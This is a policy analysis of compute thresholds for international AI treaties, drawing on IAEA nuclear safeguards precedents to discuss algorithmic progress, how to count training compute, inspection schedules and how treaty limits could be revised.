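A limit on chips restricts how fast a developer can train a model, while a compute trigger applies to the total number of operations used in training. Treaty drafters therefore need a figure for that total, much as the IAEA needed one for plutonium. The IAEA's experts could draw on what weapon designers knew about bombs. No one has comparable knowledge about dangerous AI models, and the amount of computing needed for a given ability falls every year.

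### Chips, training and weights

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and training to enrichment. Training compute then corresponds to separative work, the nuclear industry's measure of how much enrichment a plant has done. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, correspond to the enriched uranium.

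*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, and likens the amount of computing to the amount of fissile material in a bomb. Treating chips as the material suggests that a treaty should limit how many each owner has, whereas treating them as centrifuges suggests that it should limit how much work they do. The centrifuge comparison fits a compute trigger better, because a chip can start another training run after finishing one, while a bomb uses up its plutonium.

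The IAEA, however, counts material rather than the work of enriching it. Making one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of separative work, but the agency's guideline is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment without knowing how much separative work went into it. They have no good way to measure a trained model, because the size of its weights file shows how many parameters it has but very little about what it can do. A treaty therefore has to count the compute used in training.

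Unlike uranium, people can also copy weights, so a theft leaves no shortfall for inspectors to find. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Countries that obtained information about bomb design often still failed to build a bomb, whereas someone with released weights and moderate skill in machine learning can skip the training. A compute trigger therefore has to take effect before any copy of the weights is stolen or released.

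Chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive, so border detectors miss them. Centrifuges also release distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). But chips come from fewer suppliers. According to Sastry and colleagues, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

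### The definition restated for AI

Adapted to AI, the IAEA's definition would be the approximate amount of training compute for which the possibility of producing a model with a stated dangerous capability cannot be excluded. The nuclear version works because governments agreed on the harm, several states had already built the weapon, the amount of material needed changed slowly, and engineers could estimate how much material a state would lose in manufacturing.

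Governments have not agreed on a single harm from AI. They negotiated nuclear controls after seeing what the weapons could do, whereas some AI risks are still speculative, as Baker notes. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban large training runs, define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, also considers cyberattacks, fake content and help with biological weapons. A model that helps with cyberattacks may need far less computing than one that humans cannot control, so each harm would need its own compute threshold.

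Tests of finished models only partly solve this problem. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes may not be dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests a randomised trial with non-experts, which would be more convincing but can only be run once the model exists.

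The nuclear figure also started from a working example. The plutonium bombs of 1945 each contained about 6 kilograms, so 8 kilograms was a plausible amount for a beginner who would lose some in manufacturing. No such example exists for superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

Without an example of a dangerous model, the "cannot be excluded" standard leads to a very low trigger, because any training run larger than those known to be harmless might be dangerous. Drafters could set the trigger just above the largest models with a good safety record. That would be workable, but the record would soon be out of date, because a model trained next year with the same amount of compute would probably be more capable.

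Manufacturing losses are the hardest part to carry over. A developer wastes computing on experiments and failed runs. If a beginner wasted half of its computing, a model whose final run took 10^25 operations would use 2 × 10^25 in total. But a beginner can avoid much of this waste by following published methods. Unlike a state starting a plutonium programme, which cannot copy another country's stock, a beginner can also start from released weights and benefit from computing that someone else has already done, which would make the allowance for losses negative.

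### The limits in draft treaties

Several groups have proposed figures anyway. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. The table adds the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Proposal | Lowest threshold (operations) | Higher limits |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Above 10^24, only a multinational body may develop models (from a separate paper) |
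| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Ban above 10^24, or above 10^23 for post-training |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may go above 10^23; ban above 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | None |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | None, but the threshold also includes parameters and expected abilities |

The lowest and highest proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, whereas the IAEA and its critics differed by only a factor of eight over plutonium. Some of the spread comes from what each proposal would do above its threshold, since a group that wants to stop frontier development will choose a lower figure than one that wants to audit it. The rest reflects how little anyone knows about how much training compute is dangerous.

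Scher and colleagues explain their figures in some detail, though they call them best guesses. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ban at 10^24 operations because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low, and because they want a margin for better training methods. DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, would have been over the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above it.

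They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They also cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, to show how a numerical limit avoids arguments over the meaning of words. The comparison supports having a number but doesn't help to choose one, because a kiloton measures the explosion itself, while an operation is only an input to a model.

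The limit of 10^23 covers post-training, which is any further training after a model's first large run. It is meant for models that already exist when the treaty starts. Many of these models have public weights that no government can recall, but a coalition could still stop people from making large improvements to them. This limit is ten times lower than the one for new models, which makes sense because the developer starts from a model that is already capable.

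Training runs below 10^22 operations would need no approval. Scher and colleagues chose this figure partly because hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed it by accident, and partly because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to show inspectors their code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. Officials would also test these models to measure how much more capable they were becoming for the same amount of compute. The IAEA never needed such a measurement for plutonium, but a compute limit would be guesswork without it.

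### How quickly a fixed figure goes out of date

The computing needed to reach a given ability falls each year, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, using data from 2012 to 2023, that the computing needed for language models fell by about a factor of three a year. Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, at that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

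Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) also compared individual models directly and found yearly reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but it had few data points and describes the method as quite unreliable.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, estimates algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. The estimate comes from a line fitted through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. It includes gains from post-training, whereas the 2024 study covered mainly the first large training run.

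The table shows what these rates would mean for an ability that takes 10^25 operations today.

| Yearly reduction | Needed after 1 year | After 3 years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

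Even at the slowest of these rates, a ban on training runs above 10^24 would no longer prevent this ability after about two years. After three years, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 27, more than three times the cut that the IAEA's critics wanted for plutonium.

The highest estimates probably overstate the change. Developers may have tuned recent models to do well on the benchmarks researchers use for comparison. Many recent models also do more computing to answer each question, so some of the computing saved in training is done later, when the model is used. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the gain came from better data.

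The rate may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the measured gains, mostly between 2017 and 2023, to two changes that help large models more than small ones. These were the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, small developers gained less than the averages imply, and a treaty that kept runs small would also slow some of the progress. But most of that evidence predates the recent improvements in post-training, so relying on it would be risky. A treaty based on a factor of three would use an estimate towards the low end of the current range.

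More training compute doesn't always produce a better model, either. GPT-5 outperforms OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions, yet GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier versions, its first large run would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception, but a trigger set between the two models' compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the stronger model.

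### Whether compute can serve as a first filter

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are a poor way to govern AI. According to Scholefield and colleagues, one of her objections is that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern rather than a scientific law, so it may not hold. GPT-5 is a good example of this concern.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also writing in 2024, defended training compute as an "initial filter" for picking out models to examine more closely. What to do about those models would depend on later tests. They considered other measures but found that data quality has no standard unit and that a model's design is hard to express as a number. The number of parameters is easy to count, but it tends to rise with training compute, which is easier to monitor. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly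 treats a compute threshold as a trigger for identifying models that need attention.

The practical argument for using a compute threshold as a filter is that it lets governments act before training starts. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or released it.

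Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between training compute and benchmark scores. This is strong evidence that compute distinguishes very large models from very small ones. GPT-4, for example, used about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 and is clearly more capable. But a correlation measured across such a wide range could still leave compute a poor guide to which model is more capable when two models differ only by a factor of two or three, as those close to a legal threshold do.

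Heim and Koessler have the better argument if the trigger leads to a report or a test, because including a harmless model is then only a small burden. Hooker's objection is more serious for a ban, where developers below the threshold face no further check. A threshold used as a filter also fails if most dangerous models fall below it. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if training methods improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across distant sites. Heim and Koessler thought regulators might need to revise a threshold every couple of months.

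### Adding up the parts of a model

Any figure also needs a rule about which operations count toward a model's total. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This excludes the computing used by another model to generate the training data, which matters for distillation, where developers train a small model on the output of a larger one.

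Suppose the larger model has 200 billion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. It generates a trillion tokens of text, using about two operations per parameter for each token. A developer then trains a model of 10 billion parameters on that text.

| Operations counted | Total for the small model |
|---|---|
| Its own training | 6 × 10^22 |
| The above, plus writing the text | 4.6 × 10^23 |
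| The above, plus training the larger model | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The totals differ by a factor of about 200. Counting only the small model's training makes distillation appear to take little compute, although generating the text took almost seven times as much. Counting the larger model's training would put thousands of small models in the same class as frontier models, and developers who collect text from the internet may not know which model wrote it. The middle rule is the most practical, because a developer who orders a trillion tokens knows how much compute that took. It would still undercount what the small model gained from the larger one.

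Successive rounds of post-training also need to be counted together. The draft treaty's limit applies to "any post-training run" above 10^23 operations. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^22 on the same model would each stay below it, but together they would exceed 10^24. Each run needs approval, so inspectors would see them all and could refuse the later ones. A clearer rule would attach a running total of operations to the weights, and each new developer would add to the total it received.

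A total attached to the weights would also cover a developer who trains for a month with one cloud provider, saves the model and continues with another. If a developer trained several models separately and merged them, the merged model's total would be the sum of theirs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run between providers to splitting bank transactions to avoid a report. American banks have to add up a customer's cash deposits over a day, and splitting deposits to stay below the reporting threshold is a crime. A treaty could use both rules, but providers in different countries would need to share their records.

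No method of adding up training compute will cover the smallest changes to a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Doing this to a capable model makes it more dangerous and takes almost no compute. A compute trigger can apply to training that creates new abilities, but removing safeguards from existing ones would need different rules.

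Compute used after training is a separate problem, because developers can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. Adding this compute to the training total would be misleading, because a popular model would pass the limit just by answering many people. A treaty could instead require developers to report the most compute a model may use on a single task, and to test the model at that level.

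### How long a site needs to reach the limit

Nuclear planners estimate how quickly a state could produce enough material for a bomb, and the equivalent calculation for AI is simple:

time = limit / (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. The table is based on an assumed utilisation of 40 percent and on H100s rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

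| H100s at the site | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in two years rather than five, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. Inspectors should use the faster figures, since a developer trying to evade them would use the most efficient method available. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days instead of 29.

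With a limit of 10^25 operations, yearly visits would be enough for a site with up to about 300 H100s. A site with 10,000 would need a visit at least every 12 days, and even then, a visit just after the run finished would be too late. A state that diverts plutonium metal still needs a week or more to make weapon components, but a finished model needs no such step. The weights of a model with 200 billion parameters take up about 400 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send abroad in less than six minutes. Inspectors therefore have to discover a forbidden run while it is under way.

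Developers can also save a model before a visit, run something harmless while inspectors are there, and resume training afterwards. This resembles protracted diversion of plutonium, and inspectors would have to respond similarly, by comparing everything the site did over a period with what its owner declared. At large sites, they would need meters or secure logs that run continuously, and visits to check that nobody had tampered with them.

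Such a comparison has to be very accurate. A site with 10,000 H100s running all year at 40 percent utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If inspectors knew the utilisation only to within 2 percentage points, their total could be wrong by about 6 × 10^24, or six times the proposed threshold for banning new training runs. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem. Inspectors would need records of individual jobs as well as the site's total.

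The schedule would also have to speed up as training methods improved. Suppose 10,000 H100s need 29 days today to produce a model with a certain ability. If training efficiency tripled each year, the same chips would need about 10 days after one year and about one day after three. With sixfold progress each year, they would need just over three hours after three years. The IAEA has kept its conversion times unchanged for decades, but an AI inspectorate that began with monthly visits would soon have to monitor the same site continuously.

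## Who may revise the figures, and in which direction

A compute trigger that goes out of date within a year or two needs a workable procedure for changing it. Nuclear drafters put their figures in several kinds of document, some of which have been much easier to change than others.

| Figure | Location | Who starts a change | Who can stop it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective kilogram and exemption limits | Each state's safeguards agreement | The IAEA or the state | Either of them | Same formula since 1972 |
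| Significant quantity | IAEA planning practice | IAEA staff and their expert advisers | No state has a formal veto, but governments set the budget | Same values since 1977 |
| Trigger lists and dual-use list | Suppliers' common guidelines, then national law | Any member government | Any member government | Repeated revisions, often years apart |
| Annex II of the Additional Protocol | A protocol in force for 144 states | Board of Governors, on expert advice | A majority of the board | Apparently never amended |

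### Agreements, planning practice and an unused power

The effective kilogram is the hardest of these to change. About 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements, each agreement contains the formula, and amending one requires the consent of both the state and the agency. A new weighting for low-enriched uranium would take about 180 amendments. Until all of them were in force, inspectors would work under different ceilings in different countries.

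The same agreements let a state ask the IAEA to exempt small stocks from safeguards. Paragraph 37 of the 1972 model limits these exemptions to a national total of 1 kilogram of special fissionable material, 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. Plutonium counts in full towards the 1 kilogram. Highly enriched uranium counts as its weight times its enrichment, and low-enriched uranium as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. At 20 percent, both formulas count each kilogram as 0.2 kilograms, so the limit does not jump there. The IAEA could therefore exempt 5 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent, or 125 kilograms at 4 percent.

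Paragraph 37 also allows "such greater amounts as may be specified by the Board of Governors". The board can therefore loosen this control for every state at once by raising the limits, without amending any agreement. It has no power to lower them, so tightening the control would require every state's consent.

IAEA staff have more freedom with planning practice, including the significant quantity. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how they recently used it to revise their methods. In 2019 they began to standardise their analysis of the paths by which a state could obtain one significant quantity. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped them define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing that amount. Staff now call a path "near term" if the state could complete it within two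 years, and they check short paths more often than long ones.

The safeguards department finished the procedure in 2024, after informally consulting 25 board members, and had applied it to 45 states by June 2025. No government had to sign anything. But the work took five years, and the new plans had to fit the existing budget. In almost every state, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

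On paper, Annex II of the Additional Protocol best combines speed with legal force. It lists equipment and non-nuclear materials whose export a state must report to the IAEA. Article 16 of the 1997 model protocol allows the board to amend the list on the advice of an expert group open to all member states. An amendment takes effect four months after the board adopts it, without ratification.

The board does not appear to have used this power. Annex II still sets a threshold of 30 tonnes a year for exports of reactor graphite to one country, though suppliers have since cut the threshold in their own list to 1 kilogram. A supplier that sells 20 tonnes must therefore treat the sale as controlled, but Annex II does not require it to tell the IAEA. The board may have left the annex alone because a longer list would add to the duties of states that volunteered for the protocol, and 47 states with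 safeguards agreements had yet to bring it into force in June 2025.

The board moved faster in its early years. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the agency's safeguards rules of 1965, which the board extended provisionally in 1966 and again in 1968. The extensions covered more types of plant but bound a state only if its own agreement incorporated them.

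### A trigger-list revision by consensus

The Zangger Committee decides by consensus, so any of its 39 members can block a change to the trigger list. It counts eight "clarification exercises" since 1974, or about one every six years. The committee's chair sent the latest edition, Rev.6, to the IAEA on 13 November 2025, and the agency published it eight days later.

The section on heavy-water plants previously described two production methods, one based on hydrogen sulphide and the other on ammonia. Rev.6 adds three that use a catalyst to exchange deuterium between hydrogen gas and water. One combines the exchange with electrolysis, one uses hydrogen from an industrial reforming plant, and one runs the exchange at two temperatures. A new entry covers columns packed with the catalyst. Canadian engineers were running a prototype of the reforming method by about 2000, roughly 25 years before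 the list included it.

The other changes eased the controls on infrared analysers and on heavy water for uses outside reactors. Makers of medicines and semiconductors also buy deuterium, so the condition about reactor use limits the burden on ordinary trade.

The chair wrote on behalf of all the members, including Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States. Even governments at war can evidently agree on technical changes by consensus, although nothing in Rev.6 threatened a major industry in any of these countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also works by consensus, and its last full review took three years.

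After the committee agrees on a change, governments still have to write it into national law, and the IAEA circular sets no deadline for this. If a government is slow to act, its exporters could meanwhile sell a newly listed catalyst column without the conditions their competitors face.

### The small quantities protocol

The small quantities protocol shows what can happen when drafters put a rule in separate agreements and later find a mistake in it. In August 1974 the IAEA issued a standard protocol for states with little or no nuclear material and none in a facility. It suspended most of the detailed safeguards procedures while a state met those conditions. The exemption limits in paragraph 37 defined "little", so a state could hold almost 10 tonnes of natural uranium, nearly one significant quantity, without giving the agency an inventory.

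This spared many small states some paperwork. But the protocol also suspended the agency's right to inspect, so it could not check whether a state still qualified. The director general explained these limitations to the board in May 2005, 31 years after the agency issued the text. That September the board approved a revised version, which requires an initial report, allows inspections and is not open to a state that has or plans a nuclear facility.

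The board could not impose the new version on states that already had the old one. It authorised the director general to exchange letters with each government, a simple step that some governments have put off for two decades. Of the 96 states with a protocol in operation in April 2022, 26 still had the original text, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. The IAEA counted 15 at the end of 2024, and Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian article on the agency's annual safeguards statement, reported 11 at the end of 2025.

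Saudi Arabia kept the original text of its protocol for most of this period, despite what Ahmad, a researcher at King Saud University, describes as significant developments in its nuclear energy programme. In September 2023 the Saudi energy minister announced that the country would give up the protocol and accept full safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). The change took effect between July 2024 and June 2025.

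The IAEA has found one way to press the remaining states to amend their protocols. Each year it states whether a country's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, but it no longer does so for states that keep the original text. It gives as reasons the missing reports and inspections, and the time that has passed since 2005. The agency needed no one's consent for this change because the conclusion is its own judgement. Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia amended their protocols in 2025, though it is hard to tell whether losing the conclusion led them to do so.

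If treaty drafters copied a compute trigger into a separate agreement with each party, lowering it could take a long time because each agreement would have to be amended. Putting the trigger in a common annex that every agreement refers to would avoid this.

### Neptunium and americium

Spent reactor fuel also contains neptunium and americium, and a state could in principle make a bomb from either. Neither is "special fissionable material", so safeguards agreements do not cover them. The IAEA's Statute allows the board to add materials to that definition, but under the model agreement an addition applies to a state with an existing agreement only if the state accepts it. If the board had added neptunium and americium, it would have faced another round of acceptances, and plant operators would have had to account for two more elements.

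In September 1999 the board chose voluntary monitoring instead. It asked governments to agree by letter to report their exports and separated stocks. The scheme focuses on neptunium because the board saw less risk in americium. At some reprocessing plants, inspectors also check that the operator runs the process as declared, so that separated neptunium does not build up unnoticed.

This was a quick way to get information about a new risk, but a government that does not send a letter has no duty to report. Parties to an AI treaty could use the same method for computing that their definition of training leaves out, such as the computing a finished model uses to answer each question. Developers would report it voluntarily while negotiators decided whether to count it. Judging by the nuclear precedent, the voluntary scheme might last for decades.

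### Powers to change the AI thresholds

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole law. The Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new figure applies in all member states, so no government can keep using the old one. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power to change the threshold.

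Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that the EU also uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, to help determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission set this figure in guidelines, which it can revise without giving the Parliament or Council a chance to object.

The AI Act leaves some doubt about which way the 10^25 figure should move. The Commission is to consider more efficient hardware and better algorithms, and better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure. But the threshold is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, and this standard rises as the leading models improve. Digital Magazin cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The Commission should raise the threshold above that estimate if the purpose is to cover only the leading models,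 but should keep or lower it if a model with Llama's abilities is still risky.

California's procedure is slower. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold stays the same unless the legislature passes a new law, which developers can lobby against.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives much more power to one official, the director-general of its technical body. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general may immediately change the training limits and the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An emergency change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. It also appoints the director-general and can recall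 them.

If the director-general lowered the ban threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 operations and one of the two governments objected, the old threshold would return after a month, so a developer could wait until then. The draft does not specify whether the director-general could issue the same order again. Other parties to the treaty would have no vote on the council, although the thresholds would bind them too.

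Without raising the limit for everyone, the technical body could also authorise larger runs for particular purposes, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. These authorisations would be subject to the same vetoes and would resemble the exemptions for gear-cutting machines in the dual-use list.

### Pressure to raise and pressure to lower

As civil goods improve, exporters press governments to raise dual-use cut-offs, and changes in the weapon give officials little reason to lower them.

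A compute trigger comes under pressure from both sides. For example, an H100 running at 40 percent of full speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, and that the price of computing halves in two years. After two years, the same ability takes 1.1 × 10^24 operations and costs about $800,000.

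If the trigger stays at 10^25, it no longer covers this ability, although it covers more developers than before because a run of that size now costs only $7 million. Lowering the trigger to 1.1 × 10^24 would cover the ability again, along with every developer that can spend $800,000 on a run. Many of these developers would be training harmless models and would have good reason to ask for a higher figure. Raising the trigger would relieve them but would also leave models with greater abilities outside the rules.

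A consensus rule favours control in the nuclear case and developers in the AI case. If suppliers cannot agree to change a machine-tool cut-off, the control stays in place and exporters bear the extra cost. A compute trigger also stays in place if treaty parties cannot agree to change it, but developers can build more capable models below it each year. A government that wants weaker limits on AI therefore only has to block reductions.

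### Schedules, experts and votes

An automatic schedule would reverse that advantage. Suppose a treaty sets the trigger at 10^25 and divides it by three each year unless the parties decide otherwise. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10^23. Governments that wanted a higher figure would have to win a vote, and developers could plan for the reductions.

The rate is hard to choose because recent estimates of progress differ widely. After three years, the scheduled trigger for an ability that took 10^25 operations at the start would be eight times too high if training efficiency had improved sixfold a year, and about three times lower than necessary if it had improved only twofold a year. The schedule would also increase the inspectors' work every year, whether or not governments paid for more inspectors.

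Experts could correct the rate by testing what new models can do with a given amount of computing. They are better able than diplomats to notice that a trigger is out of date, but many people with the right knowledge work for AI companies. The unused power over Annex II also shows that expert advice changes nothing if the political body never asks for it. A treaty could require the experts to publish an estimate on a fixed date each year and the parties to vote on it.

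Supermajority voting would prevent one government from blocking the result. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer allows it when the parties have tried and failed to reach consensus on faster reductions. Two-thirds of those voting can then decide, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

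An AI treaty could similarly require separate majorities among states that host large data centres and states that do not. This would stop countries with nothing to lose from outvoting the hosts, while denying any one host a veto. The United States and China might still refuse to join on those terms, and a trigger that a majority can lower is of little use if the leading developers are outside the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives both countries vetoes because no agreement could work without their participation.

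A compromise would be to make reductions easier than increases. The technical body could lower the trigger at once, and the reduction would stand unless the council voted to reverse it, instead of lapsing after 30 days. An increase would need a supermajority before it took effect. Paragraph 37 does the opposite by making it easy to raise the nuclear exemption limits. The two leading governments would be more likely to accept such a rule for a reporting duty than for a ban, because a mistaken reduction would then give developers some extra paperwork instead of preventing them from training a model.

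The treaty would also need a rule for training runs already under way when the trigger falls. A developer might be 60 days into a lawful 90-day run. If the developer had to stop, it could lose millions of dollars, and its government would probably fight every reduction. If all existing runs could finish, developers might start very long ones just before each annual vote. The parties could let a declared run continue up to the number of operations in its original declaration, with inspectors checking the total.
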